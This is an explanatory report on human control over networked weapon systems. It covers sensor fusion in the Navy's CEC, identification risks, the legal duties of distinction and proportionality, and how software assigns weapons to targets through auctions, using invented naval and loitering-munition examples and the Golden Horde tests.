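# Human control over weapons and sensors that coordinate at machine speed

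## Sensors, weapons and the decision to engage

Armed forces connect sensors, such as radars and cameras, to weapons through data networks. For most of the last century, people made these connections. A radar crew, for example, found an aircraft and reported it, and an officer ordered a battery to shoot. Software now does much of this work. It can combine readings from many sensors, pick the weapon best placed to reach a target and time the shot faster than a person can follow. States have been discussing in Geneva for more than a decade how much of the decision to use force this leaves to people.

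A standard example is the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which the Navy says lets a ship launch anti-air weapons at an aircraft or missile using data from sensors elsewhere in the network. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, the system combines a ship's own readings with those of other units into *tracks*. A track is a running record of where a detected object is, how it moves and what the system takes it to be. Engineers at Johns Hopkins APL, a laboratory that has worked on CEC, wanted every unit to have an identical set of tracks, good enough for a crew to fire on data from 30 or 40 miles away as if its own radar had supplied it. This common set of tracks is the *shared picture*. A *cooperative engagement* is one in which a platform (a ship, an aircraft, a drone) fires using data or instructions from others.

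People have long fired at targets they could not see, but machines now pass targets to one another, so the question of who decided to fire may have no single answer. For example, one officer might load the limits a week ahead, another might switch on a mode that morning, a program might match a weapon to a target, and someone might watch a screen without intervening. In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), which discusses drones in Ukraine, Burak Oktenli explains that this troubles lawyers because responsibility in war depends on a foreseeable human decision, and engineers now build these systems in ways that tend to diffuse that decision.

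### Two running examples

Two invented cases, one at sea and one on land, will serve from here on.

In the naval example, three warships sail together with a surveillance aircraft overhead, and all four share their sensor data. When anti-ship missiles approach low over the water, the aircraft detects them first, because the curve of the earth hides a low missile from a ship's radar until it is close. The ships have interceptors but little time, and the ship with the best shot may not be the one whose radar has the best view. The error to guard against is the system mislabeling a track, for example by identifying a friendly or civilian aircraft as a missile.

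In the ground example, a commander sends twelve loitering munitions into an area of 10 by 10 kilometres for 40 minutes to find and destroy air-defence vehicles. A loitering munition is a flying weapon that circles over an area, searches for a certain class of target and dives into one when it finds it. The twelve munitions share what they detect so that two of them do not attack the same vehicle. A civilian road runs through the area. At launch, the commander knows roughly what sort of vehicle is in the area, but not which vehicles the munitions will find or who will be on the road 35 minutes later.

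### The five parts of an engagement decision

An *engagement decision* is the set of choices that ends in force against a particular target. A person or machine has to identify the target, authorise the attack, allot a weapon, fire, and then not call the attack off. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, divide the process further, listing tracking, cueing, prioritising and detonation as separate tasks. They argue that calling a machine "autonomous" is meaningless without naming the task. The five choices above are enough to show how a person and a machine can share a single engagement decision.

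Machines took over identification early. In air combat beyond visual range, as Scharre and Horowitz describe it, a computer identifies the other aircraft, usually from radar, and the pilot has no image of it. The pilot still decides whether to shoot, weighing height, speed and the electronic signals that mark friendly aircraft, but relies on a machine's description of the other aircraft. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) counts data fusion, the stage that produces such descriptions, among the steps that matter most, ethically as well as operationally, and warns that human judgment is being displaced from it.

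A person can authorise an attack on a single target, or can write the conditions for authorisation into *preset rules*, the limits, priorities and permitted actions that people load before the mission. A program then checks each target against those rules. The permission still comes from a person, but the program determines whether a particular vehicle falls under it.

Militaries seem to give up control over *target allocation*, the assignment of a weapon to a target, most readily. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe a Ukrainian command centre where software helps work out which drone should continue the mission, given its location, payload and chances of survival, while the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage. Fink and Westlake both say they develop such systems, so their account describes the arrangement working as intended.

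In a test on a farm in Maryland, an operator authorised an attack by five small drones with one press of a button, according to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg story. The operator identified a tank as the target, marked five patches of pixels on a camera image of it as aim points, then flipped up a safety cover and pressed the button. The drones flew the last 200 metres on their own, each locked onto its patch, and hit the tank with chalk in place of explosive.

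The fifth part is letting the attack continue, which is easy to miss because it requires no action. Impact may come seconds after launch, or hours after with a cruise missile, and the attack goes ahead partly because nobody stops it in that time. Scharre and Horowitz point out that some missiles can receive new instructions in flight through a data link, while nobody can recall a "fire and forget" weapon after launch. A machine can do this part too, if its makers have programmed it to break off when the target stops matching its description. Legal writers disagree about how much power people must keep to stop an attack. Amanda Musco Eklund's survey, which Elliot Winter cites in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, found proposals ranging from an ability to cancel or suspend attacks to direct control "at all times".

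In the naval example, the five questions can each have a different answer for a single interceptor. Software identified the missile, mostly from the aircraft's data. A captain authorised the defence by switching on an automatic mode. A program assigned the target to the second ship, whose computer fired, and a watch officer on the first ship did not intervene.

### Approval, veto and advance authorisation

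Forms of human control differ most plainly in what happens if the person does nothing. Under *approval*, the system fires only after a person agrees. Under *veto*, it fires unless a person stops it. Under *advance authorisation*, a person permits a class of attacks beforehand and need not act again.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing further | Common phrase | Naval example | Ground example |
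|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | No shot | Human "in the loop" | An officer confirms each interceptor launch | An operator confirms each vehicle over a video link |
| Veto | The system fires | Human "on the loop" | The system engages every track that fits its rules unless an officer halts it | A munition reports its target and dives unless an operator aborts |
| Advance authorisation | The system fires, and nobody has to be watching | Human "out of the loop" | The captain permits fire on any incoming missile inside a set zone | The commander permits attacks on any air-defence vehicle in the area for 40 minutes |

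Other scales make finer distinctions. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use a five-level scale, adapted from one by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, that runs from most human control to least. Approval is the third level and veto the fourth. At a level above approval, the program offers several targets and a person chooses among them, which requires more of the person than accepting or rejecting a single proposal.

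The "loop" phrases fit these arrangements only loosely. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli 2026) quotes a standard definition of "out of the loop" weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction". Taken literally, this covers almost no weapons, because someone has to launch them. The opposite problem is that an ordinary air-to-air missile can count as out of the loop because it steers itself to its target. *Principles into Practice*, a teaching card on military ethics, uses the American AMRAAM to show that the answer depends on where one draws the loop. A human is in the loop if it includes the pilot's choice to launch, but not if it covers only the missile's guidance.

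Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on autonomy in weapons, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* for dropping the "loop" phrases because they imply continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. Horowitz would instead require an informed human decision before the use of force. The criticism of the wording is fair, but people can make an informed decision and still have different amounts of control afterward. For example, an officer can divert some missiles after launch, while nobody can recall others. Asking what happens if the person does nothing helps identify this difference.

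Veto and advance authorisation also overlap. An operator who switches a ship's guns to automatic has given permission in advance, but usually stays ready to switch them off. This gives the operator a veto while there is still time to stop a shot; after that, the only control over the shot was the advance permission. Scharre and Horowitz, who broadly favour such defences, concede that supervisors may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement and able only to prevent the next one.

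A Swedish test gives a plainer case of permission in advance. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported that the drone chose what to bomb but relied on a map that a person had drawn. The human contribution ended before the drone chose its target. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, see this as the general pattern. As autonomy grows, they argue, human judgment moves to the earlier stages of design and authorisation, and deliberation at the moment of action is lost.

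### Automation, autonomy and coordination

Automation, autonomy and coordination are different things, though people often use the words as if they measured the same one. *Automation* means giving a machine a task to carry out by set rules, such as working out a missile's course from radar readings. *Autonomy* is the extent to which a machine, once switched on, decides something without a person, such as which vehicle to attack. It comes in degrees and varies from task to task, which *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) treats as generally accepted in the literature. *Coordination* means that several platforms fit their actions to one another, which people have long been able to do by radio.

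Even a simple weapon can be autonomous in this sense. A landmine is triggered by a mechanical switch, and no person chooses its victim. This is one reason autonomous weapons are hard to define. The usual definition, which the United States and the Geneva expert group on lethal autonomous weapons share in outline, covers a system that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that this definition is broad enough to include landmines and missile interceptors. It also includes the ground example. In a United Nations transcript of the expert group's 2026 discussions, the chair explained that a system still counts when people set only the class of target and the system determines which objects to engage.

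Coordination can be high while autonomy stays low, as in the best-known case, Operation Spider's Web. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SSU, attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones smuggled into Russia inside wooden cabins on lorries. Kateryna Bondar's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* (CSIS) lists four bases, from the Arctic to a Siberian airfield more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Volodymyr Zelenskyy, in an address that evening, counted 117 drones "with a corresponding number of drone operators" (President of Ukraine, *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory*, 2025). In the SSU's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*, its head, Vasyl Maliuk, recalled that the service's best operators had gathered at a control point for the attack. Dozens of aircraft burned more or less at once because people had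 planned the attack for a year and a half and each drone reportedly had its own pilot.

"One pilot per drone" was probably the plan, but some drones may have flown part of the way without one. The SSU also said that some drones lost their signal and switched to a pre-planned route using AI, and that the warhead went off automatically on contact with the target. Bondar judged the operation "not fully autonomous" and found no public confirmation that any drone had carried out an AI-assisted strike on its own. Nearly all the detail comes from the side that carried out the attack, but nothing in it suggests that the drones chose targets among themselves.

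Machines can also coordinate with one another while people still choose the target. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes a flight in which Shield AI's software managed a formation of several drones without direct human control of each aircraft. *Powered by Hivemind*, the company's own account of its trials with the same type of drone, says that an operator designated the target and that the final dive followed a command.

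The hard cases combine the two, as when the twelve munitions both choose vehicles and divide them among themselves. The rule for combining their readings then matters a great deal. Oktenli contrasts a group in which each drone attacks only when its own threshold is met with one in which a lead drone coordinates and the rest follow. Separate thresholds let an investigator check each drone's record in turn. A lead drone makes the decision easier to locate, but an enemy who deceives it deceives the whole group. Engineers and commanders settle the rule long before the flight. Oktenli argues that a commander therefore cannot find a human decision afterwards if the design did not require one.

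### The legal duties

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three basic duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. *Distinction* means attacking only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian property. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. *Precautions* means doing everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choosing methods that spare civilians, and cancelling or suspending the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that spells out these duties, also prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, as Lundgren and Wood note.

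The duties fall on people, whatever machinery they use. Oktenli writes that a commander who uses a drone swarm is bound by exactly the same duties as one who orders an artillery strike. Lawyers have argued over what that means for weapons that choose targets since Human Rights Watch attacked the whole idea of such weapons in a 2012 report. *Out of the Loop*, by Schmitt and Thurnher, was one of the responses to that report.

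In the naval example, the legality of the engagement depends almost entirely on identification. If the track is an anti-ship missile, shooting it down over open water raises few other difficulties. If it is an airliner, only calling off the interceptor can correct the mistake after launch. The ground example is harder because proportionality depends on facts that change. An air-defence vehicle may be alone in a field in the fifth minute and beside a bus on the road in the thirty-fifth. Before launch, the commander has to allow for such changes around every vehicle the munitions might find. With approval or veto, an operator with a working video link might see the bus and stop the attack. With advance authorisation, the munition dives unless its rules account for buses and its sensors can recognise one.

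## How many sensors produce one shared picture

Software often combines readings from several radars into a single track, and how it combines them limits what an officer deciding whether to shoot can know. The fullest public descriptions concern the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which Johns Hopkins APL conceived in the early 1970s and first tried at sea in 1990. A note in the reprint of Bath's *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking* reports that more than 140 American ships, aircraft and Marine Corps land units had CEC by 2018. The U.S. Department of Defense (2023) also lists versions for Australian and Japanese ships.

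### From echo to track

A radar sends out a pulse and picks up the reflection. The delay gives the distance, and the direction of the beam gives the bearing. If the reflection is stronger than a set threshold, the radar records a detection. Bath (2002), who led the group that developed CEC's tracking methods, explains that these detections are often anonymous, meaning that to a first approximation they look alike whichever object they came from.

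The software therefore has to sort detections into groups, one for each object, a step that engineers call *association*. It predicts where each known object should be by now and draws a region around that point, large enough to contain the object 99% of the time. A new detection that fits the region is a candidate for that track. The software then updates the track with a rule that, in its simplest form, is:

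new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K, the *gain*, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the new reading. If the predicted distance was 10,000 metres, the radar measured 10,100 and K is 0.3, the new estimate is 10,030. A small K smooths out random errors but makes the track lag behind a target that turns. Raising K makes the track follow turns more closely, but also lets in more of the random errors. The software then uses the new position and speed to predict the next position, and the cycle starts again.

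Mistakes in association are the most dangerous kind. When two aircraft fly close together, their tracks can swap detections, so that each track ends up following the other aircraft. Bath warns that if the crew had already labelled one track friendly and the other hostile, a missile fired at the "hostile" track would fly to the friendly aircraft, and nobody would shoot at the real attacker. Human approval given before the swap offers no protection, because the officer approved an attack on a track that now follows a different aircraft.

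Engineers can make swaps rarer by accepting only detections very close to the prediction, but then a single aircraft may produce two tracks. Seeing these dual tracks, crews may fire twice at one target or stop trusting the display. Dual tracks were still a problem ten years after CEC became fully operational. The U.S. Navy asked for money to deal with them between CEC and the E-2D, its radar aircraft, in a 2015 budget document, *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification*.

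### Sharing readings instead of finished tracks

On older military data links, such as Link-16, units share finished tracks. They determine which of them has the best track of an object, and only that unit reports it. Every other unit then chooses between the reported track and its own.

*The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), published by Johns Hopkins APL, describes how CEC units build a shared picture from their sensor readings. Each ship sends its unfiltered radar measurements to all the others. Before combining them, the software corrects for small misalignments between the ships' sensors, which would otherwise make one aircraft appear in several slightly different places. Every ship then runs the same calculation on the same readings, giving more weight to the more accurate sensors. All the ships therefore arrive at the same tracks without any of them sending out a finished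 picture.

This puts heavy demands on the radio link. Bath calculates that the network must lose no more than about one message in a hundred, and preferably one in a thousand, or the radios rather than the radars will limit the quality of the tracks. CEC units exchange short bursts of data through narrow beams on a schedule kept by atomic clocks, and the system reroutes data around broken connections without an operator. *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control* (Grant, 2002) reports that eleven units ran a four-hour stress test in February 2001 with 800 to 1,000 tracks at a time.

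Most of the public technical detail about CEC comes from the people who built it, including Grant, who managed the programme at the laboratory. The Navy's own testers did find the ship version effective in 2001. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E had too little data to judge the versions on newer ships. In one trial on a Zumwalt-class destroyer, testers could not assess how well CEC distributed data, a main purpose of the test, after another unit's equipment failed.

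### What extra viewpoints add

Combining sensors can greatly improve accuracy. A modern radar can measure distance to within about 6 metres, but it measures angle much less precisely, so at long range the position may be off by hundreds of metres to either side. A second radar viewing the object from a different direction can reduce this sideways error with its own precise distance measurement. According to Bath, this shrinks the region of uncertainty by a factor of ten or more, provided that the software models the shape of each sensor's errors exactly.

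More frequent readings also help, especially against a target that manoeuvres. An aircraft turning at 2 g strays about 40 metres from a straight line in two seconds, but only 10 metres in one. If two ships each take a reading every two seconds and pool them, the average gap between readings falls to one second, and the lag in the track falls to a quarter. Ships that pooled finished tracks would lose most of this benefit, because each track would still use readings two seconds apart.

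Several radars also cover one another's gaps. Terrain, weather or jamming may temporarily block a single ship's radar, leaving its software to estimate where the target has gone. In trials off Virginia in 1994, CEC kept tracks of targets behind heavy jamming because the ships observed them from different places. Better tracks also make swaps rarer. Bath estimates that adding readings from a slow-turning airborne radar to a track that a fast fire-control radar is already updating can reduce the chance of a swap by a factor of ten or more.

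A shared picture also gives earlier warning. A radar that starts with a precise location can accept a fainter echo than it could in a general search, so it finds the target farther away. In another 1994 exercise, a cruiser detected a test ballistic missile just after launch, and within seconds its data directed the radars of three other ships and a shore site to the missile. In the naval example, the surveillance aircraft's early detection gives the officers on all three ships more time.

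### Attaching an identity

A precise position does not show whether an object is a missile or an airliner. CEC uses *identification friend or foe* (IFF), which sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The software combines the replies with rules about an object's speed and its position relative to borders and air routes. An operator can enter these rules at a console on one designated unit, and every other unit then applies them identically.

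On a display from the 1994 firings, most tracks carried a symbol for "unknown assumed friendly". The ship due to fire had marked the target drone "unknown assumed enemy" just after the drone's launch, based on the shared data and the rules. The word "assumed" is accurate, because a correct IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is poor evidence that it is hostile. Grant acknowledged in 2002 that many threat aircraft had to be identified by inference, from the fact that they were not known friends and their flight looked suspicious. An airliner with a failed transponder, well off its usual route, could fit that description.

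The officer judges the finished symbol, which can look the same whether several kinds of evidence support it or only an unanswered IFF signal. With CEC, the crew can call up a display at most operator stations showing which sensors contribute to a track, the track's history and the rules in force, but someone has to think to look and have time to do so.

### Firing on another platform's data

In June 1994, off Puerto Rico, the Navy first fired at a target using another ship's radar data. When one cruiser ordered an attack on a drone, a second cruiser's radar immediately began to update the track more often to support the shot. Testers had set the firing ship to report no radar data of its own, so it had to depend on the other's. That first drone flew high and was fairly easy to hit. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* reports that in much harder scenarios, the missiles came within lethal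 range in almost all cases.

The missile in these trials, the Standard Missile-2, needs outside help at two points. The ship guides it in mid-flight towards the target's expected position. Near the end, a narrow radar beam lights up the target and the missile homes on the reflection. The firing ship can use remote data both to guide the missile and to aim the beam, so its own search radar does not have to detect the target. However, the ship still needs a clear line to the target for the beam. *Mountain Top* (1997), an account of later trials, describes a way round this limit in which aircraft would supply both the tracking data and the beam, so that ships and land batteries could send interceptors beyond their own horizon.

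Remote firing changes little for the crew. The laboratory's engineers described it as "essentially transparent to the combat system operators", meaning that operators work much as they would with data from their own radar. The engineers designed it this way, sensibly, because an unfamiliar procedure would not help a crew under attack. But it also means that an officer may have no particular reason to notice who supplied the data. In the naval example, the officer on the second ship might fire at a missile that only the aircraft has detected, without being able to check the track against the ship's own radar. The aircraft's crew, whose data make the shot possible, may not have made any decision.

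The US Army is building a similar network on land, the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS). A Patriot air-defence battery has traditionally depended on its own radar, but with IBCS it can fire using another unit's. CSIS's *Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS)* notes that this can let the battery defend a larger area. According to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, radars and launchers connect to a common network, and soldiers in operations centres watch the combined picture and direct the engagements. These soldiers may therefore be far from both the radar and the launcher.

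In one trial, two Army radars, two F-35 fighters and a Marine Corps radar sent tracking data through IBCS, and a Patriot battery shot down two cruise-missile targets, one carrying a jammer. CSIS's *In IBCS Test, Patriot, F-35s Intercept Cruise Missile Target* adds that the trial included software for linking IBCS to the Navy's CEC network. A track could therefore pass between services as well as between ships. In *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*, Williams (2026), technical director of the Army office responsible for IBCS, describes the network also sending an enemy missile's launch point to offensive weapons "for automated engagement or rapid-human decision". An error in the picture could then lead to an attack on a ground target as well as a wasted interceptor.

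In a July 2026 press release, *Tested and Trusted*, IBCS manufacturer Northrop Grumman announced the system's 34th consecutive successful flight test. These tests are good evidence that IBCS can bring an interceptor to a target using another unit's data, but much weaker evidence about identification, because a crew on a test range generally knows that a target is coming. DOT&E's detailed findings on IBCS are classified, but in its public summary the office tells the Army to finish correcting deficiencies that testers found.

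### When agreement is weak evidence

If three sensors identify an object as a missile, an officer will be more confident than if only one does. How much more confident the officer should be depends on whether the sensors could all be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose each of three sensors misidentifies an object 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong together is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. If all three instead copy a single identity report that is wrong 5% of the time, the chance is one in 20. The display could show three sensors in agreement in either case.

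In real networks, sensor errors are partly independent and partly shared, and a small shared cause of error is enough to remove most of the benefit of using several sensors. Suppose three sensors are each wrong 5% of the time. In 1% of cases, something misleads all three at once, such as a bad identification rule, and their remaining errors are independent. All three are then wrong together in about 1% of cases, 80 times as often as if all their errors were independent.

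The officer's real question is how likely it is that the object is a missile, given that all three sensors report one. This also depends on how common missiles are. If one object in a hundred is a missile, and each sensor is right 95% of the time about missiles and other objects alike, the answers are very different:

| Where the errors come from | All three wrong together | Chance that the object really is a missile |
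|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0.0125% | 99% |
| A shared cause in 1% of cases, otherwise independent | 1% | 47% |
| One report that all three copy | 5% | 16% |

The last figure is low, even though the report is right 95% of the time, because few of the objects are missiles. Among 10,000 objects, the report would correctly label 95 of the 100 missiles but mislabel 495 of the 9,900 other objects as missiles, so most of the alarms would be false. During an actual attack, missiles are far more common and all three figures rise, so the danger is greatest when a crew expects an attack that is not happening.

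In CEC, agreement between ships is stronger evidence of an aircraft's position than of its identity. The position data come from different radars in different places, whose random errors are largely independent. Engineers also take care not to count the same data twice. Bath notes that when units filter their readings before sending them, the receiving software needs statistically independent inputs. Ten ships that agree on an aircraft's position therefore provide ten pieces of evidence, or nearly so. To identify an aircraft, however, every ship applies the same rules, often to replies from the same transponder. If the rules are wrong or the transponder is broken, every ship will make the same mistake, so ten ships that agree an aircraft is hostile may provide only one piece of evidence.

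Common rules help ships label the same aircraft the same way, and conflicting labels can cause dangerous confusion. *Cooperative Engagement Capability* (Alexander, 2018), a Navy briefing, lists "consistent identification" among the system's benefits. But a disagreement can also be a warning that somebody is wrong, and common rules remove many of those warnings.

Networks can restore some independence by adding different kinds of evidence. Grant proposed sensors that detect signals from an aircraft's own radar, which do not depend on a transponder. Grant also expected future radars to measure the main parts of an aircraft's structure, and described analysis in which viewing an aircraft from more angles raised the chance of identifying its type correctly. Less precise sources are difficult to add without corrupting the network's existing tracks.

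In the ground example, the twelve munitions presumably carry the same camera and recognition software. If one of them classifies a civilian lorry with a crane on its back as a missile launcher, the others may well do the same, so a match from a second munition adds little evidence. A view from the other side of the lorry might expose the mistake. An operator with a live image might also catch it, because the operator's judgment does not come from the same software.

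## How weapons divide targets among themselves under preset rules

A shared picture shows where the targets are, but a person or software still has to assign weapons to them. When software does this, engineers often say that the weapons *negotiate*, meaning that the machines exchange numbers, under a procedure that people wrote, until they all hold the same list of which weapon attacks which target.

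An early scheme of this kind shared out computing tasks. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) simulated a network of computers that kept a map of vehicle traffic over a large area. A computer that needed sensor readings announced the task, who could bid and the deadline for bids. Computers with sensors compared the announcements and sent their bids to the nearest announcing computer. That computer then chose a group of bidders that covered its area with a good mix of sensors.

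Smith called this negotiation because no central computer ran it, information passed in both directions, each side judged the offers from its own point of view, and each side had to choose the other. Weapons that share out targets usually lack separate points of view, because they all work towards one goal with one set of values. None can hold out for better terms or refuse for a reason that nobody programmed. Davis and Smith (1981) acknowledged that the word was loose even for the original scheme when they titled their paper *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*.

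### The assignment problem

Researchers call the matching task the *weapon-target assignment problem*. The usual aim is to leave as little as possible of what the targets are worth, counting each by its chance of surviving. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, give the standard form:

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)

Vⱼ is the value that people gave target j, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon i stops it. The product runs over the weapons assigned to that target, and the sum runs over all the targets.

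Suppose a missile has a value of 10 and a ship fires one interceptor with an 80% chance of stopping it. The missile survives 20% of the time, so the expected value left is 2. A second interceptor with a 70% chance reduces this to 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The first shot removes 8 and the second only 1.4, so the best plan usually spreads weapons across targets. As with sensor errors, multiplying the chances is right only if the two shots miss independently.

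Software may calculate the values instead of people typing them in directly. Pytlak and colleagues describe two steps before the assignment. Software first estimates the threat from an object's type and behaviour, and then, if there are too many objects for the defences, picks out the most dangerous. The value of a particular missile may therefore come from a calculation that no officer has looked at, although people wrote its rules.

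Smith warned in a footnote against ranking tasks by a single number, which assumes that everyone agrees on what matters and that one dimension can capture it. The assignment formula relies on both assumptions. An air-defence vehicle may be a very valuable target and also be parked beside a bus, and a single number must either combine both facts or omit one.

The formula in *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of the weapons to the value of the surviving targets. It has no term for civilians, so it does not support the paper's statement that advanced assignment algorithms "minimize collateral damage". To account for civilians, a planner would have to think to forbid attacks near a road, for example, or lower the value of targets there. The formula also assumes that targets have been identified correctly. If a track labelled as a missile is really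 an airliner, the software will look for the best weapon to shoot it down.

### Solving it in one place

One computer can collect all the numbers and look for the best plan. If three ships each have one interceptor to fire at three missiles, there are 27 plans, and the computer can try them all. With 20 weapons and 20 targets, there are about 10²⁶ plans. The problem is *NP-complete*, which in practice means nobody knows a method guaranteed to be fast on every large case.

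Pytlak and colleagues report that solving the plain form above for 200 weapons and 200 targets takes at least several tens of minutes. Newer methods treat each possible set of weapons against a target as one option. They start with a few options and add another only when it would improve the plan. They can solve cases with more than 10,000 targets and weapons. Because new targets keep appearing in a real attack, Pytlak and colleagues have the software plan several stages ahead, carry out the first stage and then plan again.

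Assigning targets centrally helps accountability, because an investigator has one calculation to check. But every platform must send its data to one computer, and the whole group depends on that computer and its connections. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) contrasts this approach with auctions, which tolerate faults and work for larger groups but do not guarantee the best plan.

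### Dividing targets by auction

In an auction, each platform calculates how much its weapon would reduce the total and sends that figure as its bid. The highest bid wins, the platforms recalculate, and the bidding continues until no weapons are left or none would reduce the total further.

The platforms also need to agree on who won, even if some can reach only their neighbours by radio. In *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, Choi, Brunet and How (2009) proposed a well-known method in which neighbours compare the winning bids they know of until the whole group agrees. Their *consensus-based bundle algorithm* also lets a vehicle take on several tasks. They proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the scoring, the vehicles always reach a plan without conflicts and there is a limit to how bad that plan can be.

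This works even when the vehicles have inconsistent data about their surroundings. That is useful to engineers, but it also means that a group's target assignments can be fully consistent while some of its vehicles have wrong data about what is there.

In the naval example, suppose the three ships, A, B and C, each have time to fire one interceptor. The table gives each ship's chance of stopping each missile, with its opening bid in brackets, which is that chance multiplied by the missile's value.

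| | Missile 1 (value 10) | Missile 2 (value 6) | Missile 3 (value 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship A | 0.8 (8.0) | 0.6 (3.6) | 0.3 (1.2) |
| Ship B | 0.7 (7.0) | 0.7 (4.2) | 0.4 (1.6) |
| Ship C | 0.5 (5.0) | 0.6 (3.6) | 0.6 (2.4) |

Ship A's bid of 8 is the highest, so A takes missile 1. This leaves an expected value of 2 on missile 1, where a second shot would gain B 1.4 and C 1. B's best bid is now 4.2 for missile 2, which is higher than any of C's bids, so B takes missile 2. C could gain 1 by joining A, 1.08 by joining B or 2.4 by firing at missile 3, so it takes missile 3. The total expected value left is 2 + 1.8 + 1.6 = 5.4, and none of the other 26 plans leaves less.

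Now suppose a planner gave missile 3 a value of 1 instead of 4, perhaps because missiles of that type are often decoys. A and B bid as before. C would gain only 0.6 by firing at missile 3, so it joins B in firing at missile 2, for a gain of 1.08, and no ship fires at missile 3. C switches targets when the value of missile 3 falls below 1.8, but an officer entering 1.7 or 1.9 before the mission would have no particular reason to know that. The preset value determined the outcome, and nobody chose to pair C with missile 2 or to let missile 3 through. It is harder to say whether setting such values counts as a human decision to attack.

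The type of auction also affects which target each weapon fires at. Mammadov and colleagues point out that the simplest auction in the 2009 work gives each task to a single agent. Under that rule, C could not join B and would fire at missile 3 even at a value of 1.

The method that Mammadov and colleagues propose allows several weapons per target. It accepts many bids in one round, provided that no two involve the same weapon or the same target, and they prove that the total gain is the sum of the gains from each bid. In the first round, B's winning bid would rule out C's bid for missile 2, so C would take missile 3. In the second round, C would move to missile 2, because the move would reduce the expected value left from 4.2 to 3.72. But users can stop the method early to reduce radio traffic, which could give away the platforms' positions. If the fleet stopped after one round, it would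 fire at a missile that it would have left alone after the second.

The cost assigned to an interceptor could change the result again. If it were 1.2, C would gain too little from any shot and would hold its fire. The standard form that Pytlak and colleagues use does not allow this because it requires every launcher to take a target.

Auctions can also produce a poor plan. Suppose two missiles each have a value of 10. Ship A has a 90% chance of destroying missile 1 and an 80% chance of destroying missile 2, while ship B has an 80% chance against missile 1 and only 10% against missile 2. A wins missile 1 with a bid of 9, and B is left with missile 2. The expected value of the surviving missiles is then 10, but it would be 4 if the ships swapped targets. Neither ship can improve the plan by changing targets alone, so the method of Mammadov and colleagues would stop there. A central computer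 would find the swap at once, and an officer looking at the four probabilities might find it too.

### Golden Horde

In its Golden Horde programme, the US Air Force dropped bombs that divided targets among themselves. Engineers fitted Small Diameter Bombs with a radio, a sensor that homes on GPS jammers and a processor with coordination software. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies* compares the software to a quarterback calling a play in American football. A *play* is an established behaviour that the bombs can switch on or off as a group under preset conditions.

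A mission planner also loaded constraints before the flight. The laboratory calls these "Rules of Engagement", although they were settings in the bombs' software, not orders to people about when they might use force. According to Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight*, once the bombs are in contact, the software checks the mission's objectives and an onboard playbook, then picks a play.

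| Test | Bombs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2020 | 2 | The software picked two priority targets, but the bombs hit a fallback point |
| 19 February 2021 | 4 | The software divided several targets among the bombs and timed the hits together |
| 25 May 2021 | 6 | The bombs accepted a new target sent from the ground, and two hit one location together |

In the first test, an F-16 released the bombs, which then connected with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Under the planner's constraints, the jammer was not the most important target, so the software kept searching and identified the two that were. But someone had loaded the wrong software, so the new guidance commands never reached the bombs' navigation systems, and the bombs flew to a fail-safe location.

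The programme's principal investigator was "very pleased" because the networking had worked well. From outside the programme, The War Zone's *The Age Of Swarming Air-Launched Munitions Has Officially Begun* judged the test "not a complete success". Both judgements are reasonable, but the failure matters for anyone who wants to reconstruct a decision afterwards, because a record of the bombs' target assignments would have shown two priority targets, but the bombs landed elsewhere. A fallback point on a test range is safe because the range is empty, whereas one beside the civilian road in the ground example would be safe only if the planner's information about the traffic were still right.

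The team had fixed the software by February, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration*. The four bombs in that test also identified a target that appeared during the flight. People had set the priorities and permitted behaviour, and the software chose which bomb went to which target.

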